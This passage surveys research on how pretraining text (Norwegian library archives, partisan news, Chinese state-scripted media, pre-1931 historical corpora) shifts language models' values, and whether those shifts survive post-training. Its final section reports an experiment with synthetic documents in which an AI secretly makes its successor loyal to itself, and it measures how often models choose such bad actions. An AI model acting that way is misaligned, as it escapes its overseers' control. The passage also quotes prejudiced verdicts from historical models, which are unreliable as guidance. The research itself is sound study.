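Mímir's computing use gives a rough estimate of what a smaller experiment would need. Its core and subset runs went through about 865 billion words in 270,000 GPU-hours, so one full run of a 7-billion-weight model took around 50,000. A model with 1 billion weights needs about a seventh of the computing per word. At that size, a run of 100 billion tokens would take roughly 2,800 GPU-hours, and 15 runs (three corpora with five seeds each) would take about 42,000, less than a sixth of Mímir's total. *DataDecide* (2025), which supplied the 25 corpora and models that Yahia and colleagues tested, shows that such an experiment is practical. It trained models of 14 sizes, up to 1 billion weights, on every corpus to test how well small models predict which text is best for larger ones.

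That kind of prediction may work less well for values than for skills. In Minder and colleagues' dilemmas, the advantage of adding comments from the start grew from about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, to 19 in the larger one. A larger model might therefore show an effect of the archive even if small models didn't. Four runs at Mímir's full size, two with newspapers and two with the matched control, would take another 200,000 GPU-hours. The whole experiment would still use slightly less computing time than Mímir did.

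Testing the existing Mímir models could give a rougher answer much sooner. The library's report mentions releasing them, and anyone with access could give them a questionnaire in a few hours. The best comparison would be between the models trained on subsets, since they all started from the same base model and trained for the same number of extra steps. One subset consists of books originally written in Norwegian and another of books translated into Norwegian, so both models learned from edited books in the same language, but only one learned mainly from Norwegian authors. The translated set is about a third the size of the other, so its model went through each book more often, and each subset has only one model. Even so, if the two models gave the same answers on authority, religion and the welfare state, it would be harder to argue that a nation's own books give a model the nation's values.

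## What politically slanted and state-scripted text does to a model

Several teams have trained models on text with a known political slant and then questioned them, but nobody has published such a test of the Mímir models. The teams used text from partisan news sites, rival encyclopaedias and the Chinese press rather than national libraries. That text was also more one-sided than a library's collection is likely to be, so the same amount of library text would probably have a weaker effect.

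### Partisan news and forum posts

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which the researchers continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six American corpora of about equal size. Three corpora held news, one each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The other three held Reddit posts, one each from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning sections of the site. The researchers first removed hateful posts and articles because they wanted to test the effect of respectable but slanted text.

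They measured the result with the Political Compass, an online test of 62 statements. It scores economic views from left to right and social views from liberal to conservative, each on a scale from −10 to 10. RoBERTa can only fill in missing words, so they gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and another model judged whether the reply agreed with it.

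Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. Most changes were small, but left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. News, the closest of these sources to a newspaper archive, changed RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 points on average and its economic score by 0.90, which is less than 5 percent of either scale. Training on more text, or for more passes, did not push the model to the extremes.

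Small changes in score could still affect the models' behaviour. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa to recognise hate speech. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people, and the one trained on right-leaning news scored 88.8. On hate speech against men, the right-leaning version scored higher, 86.9 to 85.6.

They also noticed that RoBERTa and its relatives were more socially conservative than the GPT models. They suggested that books in the pretraining data might be one reason, since older books tend to be less liberal than the web. That would matter to a library, but the books they meant were those in BookCorpus, which are largely recent self-published novels and so are poor evidence about old books.

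### Two encyclopaedias on the same subjects

In a November 2026 experiment reported in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues matched 52,304 political articles in Wikipedia with their counterparts in Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by xAI's Grok model. They trained one copy of each of two Qwen3 models on the Wikipedia versions and another copy on the Grokipedia versions, using about 170 million tokens each time.

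They measured how readily each model accepted a user's argument over a five-turn conversation, not the model's own opinions. Another model played the user, arguing from either left-wing or right-wing values, and each kind of user defended both sides of every proposition. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user might oppose it because the state is overreaching. The table shows how much more often the models accepted the left-wing user's argument, in percentage points.

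| Model | No added text | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

Training on Grokipedia removed the left-wing advantage in both models. Training on Wikipedia also reduced it, by 5.7 points in the larger model, or 40 percent as much as Grokipedia did. Without the Wikipedia comparison, Elbouanani and colleagues would have attributed the whole change to Grokipedia's slant. Comparing Borealis only with Gemma risks the same mistake.

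The remaining gaps between the two encyclopaedias, 14.4 and 8.5 points, are probably too large to be noise in the questions, but the researchers used only one random seed. Grokipedia is also machine-written, unlike Wikipedia, and its style may have contributed to the gaps. Still, this is good evidence that the choice of source can change how a working assistant treats its users, even when the sources cover the same subjects.

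### Economic opinions that spread to other topics

Slanted text on one subject can also affect a model's answers on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote 200 questions about economics and had a model answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective. The answers were in dry academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked the copies about other subjects, such as criminal justice, the environment and holiday plans.

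On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning answers moved the model's responses on other topics an average of 0.186 to the right, and the left-leaning answers moved them 0.168 to the left. Even the balanced answers moved the model somewhat to the right. Graham and colleagues think the model partly infers what sort of person would write such answers, then answers other questions as that person would. If so, a newspaper archive with a consistent position on economics might change a model's persona as well as its views on tax.

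Some of the spread may come from a learned association with the words "left" and "right". The researchers also asked the models to choose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork. The original model chose the right-hand option 47 percent of the time. Training on right-leaning economics raised this to 54 percent, and training on left-leaning economics lowered it to 42 percent. Choices between east and west did not change, which suggests that the shift was tied to those two words.

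This experiment resembles training on an archive less than the encyclopaedia experiment does. Every example was an assistant's answer to a question, every answer in a set took the same side, and training made four passes through the set. The effect was also much smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an earlier relative of the model behind the Borealis preview, which shifted by 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

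The shift also weakened when Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary assistant replies. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning model still differed clearly from the original on only two of ten topics. The Borealis preview had more than six words of other text for every word of newspapers, but its newspaper portion is far larger than 200 answers, so the ratio alone is not enough to predict the effect.

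### Chinese state text in training data

The most thorough work on real political text concerns China. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies that trace state-coordinated media (news that a government has scripted or selected for publication) from the web into models and their answers.

In the first study they looked for such news in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They started with about 531,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research by some of the same authors had classified as printed from government scripts. They added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping. They then measured how many five-word sequences each article shared with each of the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX. Two research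 assistants checked pairs just above the threshold for a match and judged that 86 and 95 percent of them involved copying.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched state articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Most matches shared passages with a state article rather than reprinting it in full. Only 12 percent of matches came from known government or news sites, and the rest came from other sites that had copied the state's wording.

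Such copying would also complicate a Norwegian experiment. Removing newspaper websites from the text that all the models share would leave passages that blogs, forums and public bodies had copied from newspapers. Researchers would have to search by web address, as Li and colleagues did, and also for matching passages, as Waight and colleagues did.

The second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on the state's text. The researchers collected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave models the first ten words, and checked whether they produced something close to the other ten. GPT and Claude models did so for 3 to 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Repetition in the training data is a better explanation for this than the predictability of official phrases, because the state phrases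 in CulturaX had a wider range of continuations than the ordinary ones.

### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on three corpora. The scripted and unscripted news came from the same collection of 46 Chinese newspapers.

| Added text | How the researchers selected it | The model's answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
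|---|---|---|
| None | | Yes, the central government holds the power |
| Scripted news | Articles printed from government scripts | No, China is a democracy |
| Other state-controlled news | Unscripted articles on similar topics, from the same years and of similar length | No, it has a hybrid system |
| General web text | Pages of similar length with little or no overlap with state-coordinated media | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |

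The researchers saved a copy of each model after every 6,400 training examples. They then fine-tuned every copy to answer questions, using the same 6,706 instructions, most of them in English. The copies answered 144 questions in Chinese about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama model that had received only the fine-tuning, and chose the answer more favourable to China.

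After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new model won almost 80 percent of the comparisons. Those examples contain at most 3.3 million tokens, compared with 2 trillion in Llama 2's original pretraining. The other two corpora also made the answers more favourable, though to a lesser degree, so some of the effect came from training on Chinese text of any kind.

The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most useful one for archives because both come from newspapers under the same government. It suggests that scripting has an effect beyond ordinary Chinese journalism. However, the articles were only roughly matched by topic, with categories as broad as "local politics", so the scripted ones may have covered more flattering events.

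A win rate shows how often answers became more favourable, but not by how much, so a model whose answers all became slightly warmer could win as often as one that reversed its position. Waight and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately, and scripted news again had the largest effect. They got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B and with a training method that adjusted fewer parameters, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

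The effect was weaker with fine-tuning instructions translated into Chinese. That version is more like Borealis, which the library fine-tuned for use in Norwegian.

Answers about China changed much more than answers about other countries. The change carried over into other languages, especially traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing systems share many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training text. Bokmål shares a lot of vocabulary with Danish, so if training on Norwegian newspapers changed a model's answers in Bokmål, its answers in Danish would probably change too.

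Waight and colleagues treat this experiment as evidence that the mechanism is plausible, not as a simulation of commercial training. They trained their model on the scripted news at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence, with no other text mixed in. They also point out that scripted articles are more tightly controlled than most of the text the Chinese state influences. The 80 percent figure therefore does not show what happens when state text makes up 1.64 percent of a corpus.

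### The same question in two languages

Outsiders cannot retrain commercial models without the state's text, but they can check whether the models answer more favourably about China's government in Chinese than in English, as training on that text would probably cause them to do. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in both languages. The researchers had translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and the assistants did not know which answer came from which prompt. On questions about China, they judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent on other questions, which is about chance.

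When language models judged, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in between. The larger model in each family showed the greater difference. The fifth study repeated the test and found the same pattern with 952 questions mentioning Xi or the Communist Party that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

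Propaganda is not the only possible cause. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China for other reasons, including patriotism and fear of punishment, and the general web text in the Llama experiment also had some effect. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that changing the prompt's language was particularly effective at shifting nine models' positions, and attributed this to pretraining data. But neither study could remove a source from a commercial model's training data to see whether the difference disappeared.

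A model's developer can influence its answers more consistently than the language of the question does. Waight and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with China's DeepSeek-R1 and found that DeepSeek's answers about China were more favourable for 99 percent of the questions, in both Chinese and English.

### Countries with free and controlled media

The sixth study comes closest to Norway's situation because Norway is one of the countries it covers. Waight and colleagues selected 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. These languages include Norwegian, Polish, Turkish and Vietnamese. They asked four GPT and Claude models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the country's language. A judge model then chose the answer more favourable to the country. The researchers compared the results with press freedom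 scores from Reporters Without Borders.

The less free a country's media, the more often the local-language answer was the more favourable one. In the freest group (Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Estonia and Lithuania), the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in both languages, and the GPT models' were, if anything, less favourable in the local language. Waight and colleagues connect this with research showing that competing news outlets can create demand for negative news.

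They tried to rule out two other explanations. The first was that English-language text might be hostile to authoritarian governments, so they repeated the comparison with Spanish and Chinese in place of English. The pattern held except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. The second was that models might answer more warmly in some languages whatever the topic, so they also asked about the United States and China in each language. On those questions, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared.

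This is a correlation across 37 countries that differ in wealth, religion and much else. The label "pro-government" is also too narrow for the measure, because an answer that praised an opposition leader could count as favourable to the country. About a quarter of the questions concerned named politicians, and roughly half of those politicians were from the opposition.

The models in these audits date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues reproduced the results on memorised phrases, Chinese and English answers, and the 37 countries with the newest models available when the paper came out, but they have not repeated the training experiment on anything newer than Llama 3.1. Readers can explore the data on a companion website. Waight and colleagues warn that companies could hide the difference between languages without removing the influence of state media, for example by translating every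 question into English before the model answers.

### From scripted news to a national archive

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mainly in one country. A smaller study in the same paper, on countries' vaccination schedules, suggests that public health authorities, and not only propaganda departments, can influence models in a similar way.

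Norwegian newspapers meet the conditions on quantity and language. They supply 13.5 percent of the words in the Borealis mixture, about eight times the share of Chinese web documents that matched state-coordinated media. Norwegian is also a small language with few speakers abroad, and Nynorsk has even fewer users.

National-heritage corpora do not meet the condition on consistent phrasing, because a deposit library keeps both Labour and Conservative papers, and both employers' and union magazines. On Ceron and colleagues' stance scale, a library with 60 articles in favour of a policy and 40 against would score 0.2, while a set of articles that all support it would score 1. A model trained on that library might move only slightly towards the more common view.

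Parts of an archive are repetitive. Many newspapers print the same story from the news agency NTB with few changes, and ministries reuse standard phrases in report after report. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated, so keeping every copy adds to the problem. Removing duplicates before training would reduce it without excluding any viewpoint.

Researchers could run a direct test by continuing one model's pretraining on Norway's censored newspapers of 1940–45 and another's on the resistance press, matched by date and subject. They might not need much text, since an effect appeared in the Llama experiment with about 3 million tokens. This would come closer than the Chinese studies to testing a heritage corpus, but it would show the effect of a censored part of the archive rather than the whole.

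For the rest of the collection, the results from countries with free media give little reason to expect a shift towards the government. Norwegian text could still affect the values a model expresses on other subjects, such as wolves, wages or child-rearing. Waight and colleagues did not test these subjects; they asked about leaders, institutions and the political system.

Training on a newspaper archive may well change a model most on matters where rival papers agreed. Labour and Conservative papers argued over tax rates for decades, but for much of that time both treated public hospitals and the monarchy as a normal part of Norwegian life. On such subjects an archive can be nearly as one-sided as scripted news, even though nobody told the papers what to say. A test of the archive's effects should therefore include political statements that almost every paper took for granted as well as some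 that divided them. If the archive works as these experiments suggest, the model's answers should change more on the statements that the papers took for granted.

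## What models trained only on old text show

Opinions that nearly every newspaper once took for granted are easiest to recognise after a society has given them up. Heritage corpora are likely to contain many such opinions, because libraries can most easily release text that is out of copyright. In the United States, that now includes everything published before 1931. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Chronologic* (2026) that the supply of free English text peaks in the century up to that date.

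If old text can change a model's values, the change should be largest in historical models, which learn only from text published before a chosen date. These models are only loosely comparable to a national model, since scanned books of any age make up just 1.7 percent of the Borealis mixture.

### Keeping later knowledge out

The largest well-documented example is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases, all meant to date from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on text that ends just before the First World War. Its corpus has 54 billion tokens, 97.7 percent of them from Harvard Library's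 scanned books.

Text selected by date can still include modern writing, because a catalogue may give the wrong year or an old novel may come with a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find documents with anachronistic wording and removed them, but talkie can still give some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues deleted library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, and built the model's vocabulary of word pieces from the old text alone.

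To build the corpus for a Chinese model, Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This simple rule failed badly. It assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century, and the resulting corpus contained little from after 1644 except stray modern material. A library that wants to measure the influence of one decade's text will need to check the dates of its texts carefully.

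Researchers test a model's cutoff by measuring how low a probability it assigns to descriptions of dated events. The measure, called "surprise", is the sum of −log₂ p over a description's tokens, divided by the description's length in bytes. For talkie, surprise rises after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in historical models after their cutoffs, while surprise stayed comparatively flat for Llama 3.1 8B.

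Liu also used surprise to measure the effect of adding archive text. Two small models had the same design, but one was also trained on later court records. Relative to a modern model, the model without those records had surprise scores about 33 percent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. With the records, the difference was 16 percent. The two models began to differ in the 1820s, when the added records start, which suggests that the records improved the model's knowledge of the years they covered. This test measures knowledge, though, and a similar test for values would need moral statements instead of events.

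### Turning them into assistants

Post-training could undo much of this work. The usual example conversations contain modern answers, many written by modern models. They would teach a historical model later facts and a twenty-first-century idea of how an assistant should behave. Luo and colleagues argue that removing modern facts from the examples is not enough, because the wording still reflects modern habits.

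To solve this, they built every answer from an old source passage. A program rejected any answer containing a word not in the passage, apart from function words such as "the" and "thou". For the first 1,000 examples, Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the answers and people checked them. A version of TypewriterLM trained on those examples then wrote the questions for nearly 288,000 more.

Levine and colleagues began in a similar way, with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, trained the model towards the ones it preferred, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this feedback makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After it, an earlier version wrote in bulleted lists. Feedback from a modern model may have softened the content of talkie's answers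 as well as changing their layout, so the base model is better evidence of how old text affects values.

### Moral and social judgements

The most detailed published moral verdicts from talkie come from *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a preregistered experiment by Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. They assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talk to either talkie (121 people) or GPT-5.5 (119). Each person then predicted how the model would complete four sentences with a moral verdict and a reason.

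Talkie's output described the death penalty for murder as justifiable because no punishment could be too severe for so dreadful a crime. It also described striking or spanking a misbehaving child as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful", on the ground that racial differences were hostile to harmony. Other sentences were about married women's paid work, contraception, abortion and women in high political office.

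Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve sentences, but the way the sentences were chosen made disagreement likely. Eight came from old Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. For those four, the researchers picked the question in each category on which public opinion had moved most. They describe the twelve as a sample of contested moral positions, not of moral topics in general. The two models might well agree on less contested questions, such as whether people should repay their debts.

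The published verdicts also look more definite than the models' answers were. The researchers sampled 25 answers to each sentence and picked one by hand, favoring the side the model took most often, and did not edit it. The answers on euthanasia and spanking included both sides. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so the researchers required it to choose one.

Yakura and colleagues then compared talkie's verdicts on the eight Gallup subjects with the oldest available polls, and the verdicts matched the majority view on five. Tossing a coin for each subject would do at least that well 36 percent of the time, so the comparison gives little reason to treat talkie's verdicts as the views of people in 1930. The mismatches are not strong evidence against talkie either, because the polls date from 1936 to 1969 and opinion could have changed before the later ones. It is also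 not quite clear which version of talkie gave the verdicts, since one appendix describes the model as having no instruction tuning, while another calls the version that participants used instruction-tuned.

Before and after the task, participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. But participants knew which kind of model they had, and they had just discussed subjects on which the past looks worst. The result shows that talkie can change people's picture of the past, but not whether that picture is accurate.

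In the Polish project *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) tried to measure how often models produce prejudiced text unprompted. He trained models from scratch on 3.1 billion words from 1800 to 1918, mostly from periodicals. He gave the largest model 2,577 openings from texts that named no national, ethnic or religious group, and 12.4 percent of its continuations mentioned one. He read 32 of these 320 mentions and judged three to be prejudiced, which works out to roughly 1 percent of all continuations. Because he read so few, the true rate could easily be less than half or more than twice that. Five modern models that judged a similar set rated between 6 and 40 percent of the mentions as prejudiced.

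The same models wrote hostile or invented claims about Jews when Kocur prompted them with a period phrase about "the Jewish question". The largest model continued a neutral newspaper opening with a birth notice, an art exhibition and a millers' meeting. Old archives are full of such notices, so a model could learn their prejudices and still seem harmless in most conversations. Researchers testing a heritage corpus should therefore read ordinary output and also ask directly about the groups its authors looked down on.

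There is less evidence on Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth state in *History LLMs* that their method reproduces the beliefs and normative judgements of a period more reliably than prompting a modern model does, but they give no measurements. The family would be well suited to a test of values, because researchers could ask each model the same moral questions and check whether the answers change by more than chance as the cutoff moves forward.

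Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and the same amount of computing, but on web text. Testing both base models on the twelve sentences, plus others on topics where opinion has hardly changed, would avoid the differences in size and developer between talkie and GPT-5.5.

### Whose past the models represent

Even a model that reliably sounded like 1900 might represent only some of the people alive then. Chronologic tests this with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. The researchers deliberately looked for books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and books published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo. Many questions specify a social position. One asks how Baman Das Basu, a nationalist historian, would have described in 1922 the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education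 in India. Basu's text credits Indians, while one of the wrong answers, from a colonial commission of 1882, credits Macaulay.

In one version of the test, the researchers checked whether a model assigned the highest probability to the authentic answer. This is the closest thing yet to a matched comparison between old and modern text:

| Kind of question | talkie (base model) | Its modern twin |
|---|---|---|
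| Fill in a missing phrase, sentence or topic sentence | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Write as a particular author or character | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Training on old text clearly made talkie better at recognising old answers. But it did worst on the second row, which depends most on social position. Each question had three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would score roughly 13 to 25 percent. The test also mixes style with opinion, so talkie could prefer Basu's answer because of its phrasing.

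When the models wrote their own answers to this second kind of question, talkie's assistant version scored 32.9 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, on a scale where authentic answers average 90. GPT-5.4 lost almost 14 points when Underwood and colleagues gave it the wrong social context, so it was adapting to the position it was told to take. Modern models still tend to exaggerate the past, for instance by making female characters too pious. Training on a century of text does not by itself teach a model to distinguish the views of 1840 from those of 1920. Talkie's answers instead read on average as if written about 13 years after the date requested, perhaps because more of its corpus comes from the later decades.

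A deeper objection is that a model of texts may not be a model of what their writers thought. Underwood and colleagues raise it, citing the researcher Thierry Poibeau. People do not publish everything they think, and training may blur the differences among those who published. Yakura and colleagues accept much of this and describe a historical model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved. Göttlich and colleagues report a related warning from a workshop, that such models inherit inequalities in which texts survive in archives and which are digitised.

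Old text can change a model's answers whether or not its writers were representative of their country. But if they were unrepresentative, there is less reason to treat those answers as the nation's values. For example, a model trained on Norwegian books from 1900 could disapprove of strikes because employers wrote more books than dockers did.

### Dating a model's values

If training on an archive does make a model's values older, a method from Daryani and colleagues could measure by how much. They tried it on four modern models. They asked each model how people in a given country would answer World Values Survey questions, without naming a year, and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They then found the survey wave in which the country's real position was closest to the model's. For Claude Opus 4.8, the closest wave was on average 7.0 years older than the latest one across 36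 countries. The average was 6.0 years for GPT-5.5, 4.7 for Qwen3.6-Plus and 4.5 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

These lags are probably exaggerated. The wave closest to a model can be older than the latest one but never newer, so any random error makes the model look out of date. With three or four waves per country, picking a wave at random would give an average lag of 1.1 to 1.2 waves. Claude's lag was 0.97 waves and Gemini's was 0.67. Averaged across countries, all four models were nearest to the latest wave, so their pictures of countries may be less dated than the figures in years suggest.

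To use the method on a model trained on an archive, researchers would have to ask for the model's own answers without naming a country. They could then find the survey wave closest to the archive model's answers and the one closest to its matched control's. Random error would affect both dates, so the difference between them would be more informative than either date alone. Norway is not among the 40 countries in the study, which required at least three surveys since about 1999, so a Norwegian test would need another series of polls.

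Even a clear difference could have more than one cause. A model might resemble the Norway of 1990 because it was trained on old Norwegian text or on recent text from a more religious country. The survey also began only in 1981, so a model with the values of 1930 could at best be matched to the earliest wave.

Asking a modern model to imagine the past would not fill the gap. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compared six models' predictions for different years with real survey answers. It found that the predictions stayed close together across years and that naming a year did not reliably improve them. For periods before polling, Underwood and colleagues suggest measuring how the probability a model assigns to advice from a 1910 conduct book changes when the model is told that the text comes from another decade or country. They conclude that no model they tested is yet accurate enough for this.

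### Old text as a small part of the mixture

No published study appears to have measured how old text affects a model's values when it is a small share of pretraining data. A rough estimate is possible if the effect is proportional to that share. Suppose a model trained only on old text says children should always obey their parents in 80 percent of its answers, and one trained only on modern text does so in 30 percent. Scanned books make up 1.7 percent of Borealis. Replacing that share of the modern text with old text would raise the 30 percent figure by less than one percentage point, which a test with a few random seeds would probably miss. Replacing 44 percent, about the share of Common Corpus that comes from heritage collections, would raise it by 22 points.

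The effect on everyday answers could be smaller, because a model can learn to keep old and modern writing apart. When Kocur gave the modern Polish model Bielik text in pre-1918 spelling, its continuation used the old spelling for 55 percent of the relevant words. GPT-6 Astra can write convincingly in the style of 1884 when asked, but doesn't answer ordinary questions that way. Its post-training probably explains part of this, but a modern reply is also the natural continuation of a question in modern spelling. Models may also learn less per word from old scans. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, models trained on uncleaned machine-read text achieved only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions.

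Modernising an archive's spelling could weaken that separation. If a library changes *sprog* to *språk* throughout a newspaper from 1900, it removes one of the signs that the opinions are old. The model may then be more likely to repeat those opinions when asked a present-day question. The same risk applies to subjects the modern web hardly covers, such as the customs of a particular valley, because most of what the model learns about them will come from old text.

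A small amount of old material can also have broad effects late in training. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on outdated bird names gave it a general nineteenth-century persona, although the effect was much weaker in open-weight models. Because every example pushed the model in the same direction, this work is closer to the economics experiment by Graham and colleagues than to pretraining on an archive. It is a better guide to what might happen if a library turned its old books into example conversations.

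Researchers could replace the rough calculation with a measurement by training small models on mixtures with 0, 2, 10, 50 and 100 percent old text. They should ask each moral question in both modern and period spelling. If the old answers appear only with the old spelling, the model has learned a separate way of answering period text, and its usual answers have not changed.

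## What remains after post-training

People who use a national model talk to the post-trained assistant, so an archive matters to them only if its effect survives post-training. In Mímir and in the Chinese media experiment, where most of the instructions were in English, an effect of the added text survived fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, but the published recipe for OLMo 3 has more than two million.

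### Overwriting or selecting

Researchers hold two broad views of what post-training does. The first is that it replaces the outlook a base model learned from its corpus with that of the people or programs that wrote the example conversations. *Value Drifts* (2025) gives this view some support. The study took a small Llama 3 model that had learned from example conversations and trained it further on two popular preference datasets, using three methods. The model's stances on abortion and other topics hardly changed, so the example conversations seem to have settled them. This doesn't show how much of those stances came from pretraining.

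On the second view, post-training picks out and refines one of the many characters that a base model can write as, and the assistant inherits that character's values. This hypothesis, called the persona selection model, comes from researchers at Anthropic, and Minder and colleagues build on it.

The two views predict different effects from adding an archive to the training data. If post-training overwrites what a model learned in pretraining, a model trained with Norwegian newspapers and one trained without them should end up alike. If post-training selects among the characters a model learned in pretraining, the newspapers might strengthen one of them, such as the cautious editor of a regional daily. The assistant might then adopt some of that editor's values. If it didn't, the editor would appear only when a user asked for an editorial.

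The evidence for overwriting includes an experiment on concern for animals. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On a 26-question test, the copy trained on documents scored 76.8 percent and the other scored 40.4 percent. They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 of these, the copy trained on documents scored 47.9 percent and the other scored 41.7 percent. After 5,000, the scores were 52.2 and 51.7 percent.

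About two thirds of the gap closed because the first copy's score fell, and the rest because the second copy's score rose. The second copy improved after training on unrelated instructions, which suggests that the test partly measures how well a model answers questions. Even so, training on a few thousand examples removed most of what the first copy had learned from the documents.

This result is discouraging for Borealis because the National Library of Norway trained the preview in a similar order to Brazilek and Tidmarsh, adding documents to a model that was already an assistant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this order may explain why the effect faded, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since ordinary fine-tuning also greatly reduced compassion in a separate experiment that started from a base model.

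The kind of post-training probably matters too. In that separate experiment, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers, did not have the same effect. A possible explanation, from research cited in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), is that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point, while fine-tuning on examples tends to make it memorise them. The paper also cites safety research in which behaviour from pretraining was harder to remove than behaviour from later training.

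### Changing what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tested on a much larger scale whether the effects of pretraining data survive post-training. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, most of it web text, and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they removed most of the text about AI with a blocklist that flagged 9.3 percent of the main corpus. For others, they added synthetic news articles, research papers, film plots and other documents, amounting to about 1 percent of the corpus. Each document described an AI in a high-stakes situation, such as having the chance to secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The AI behaved well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

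All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and then about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the worse of two actions. The prompts told the base models that they were AIs, and told the assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
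| Left as it was | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Good behaviour added only at the very end | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Bad behaviour added only at the very end | 73.5% | 42.6% |

Documents about good behaviour lowered the rate by 35.5 points in the base model and 24.2 points in the assistant, so about two thirds of the effect remained after post-training. The share ranged from 61 to 81 percent with other system prompts or none. The effect was similarly large on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no documents, so the models had not just memorised the answers.

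The model trained without most of the AI text is a closer analogue to an archive, because the text removed was ordinary writing rather than documents produced for the experiment. After post-training, the difference fell from 13.8 points to 5.8, and to 4.1 without a system prompt. Ordinary text had a smaller effect than the synthetic documents, and less of that effect remained.

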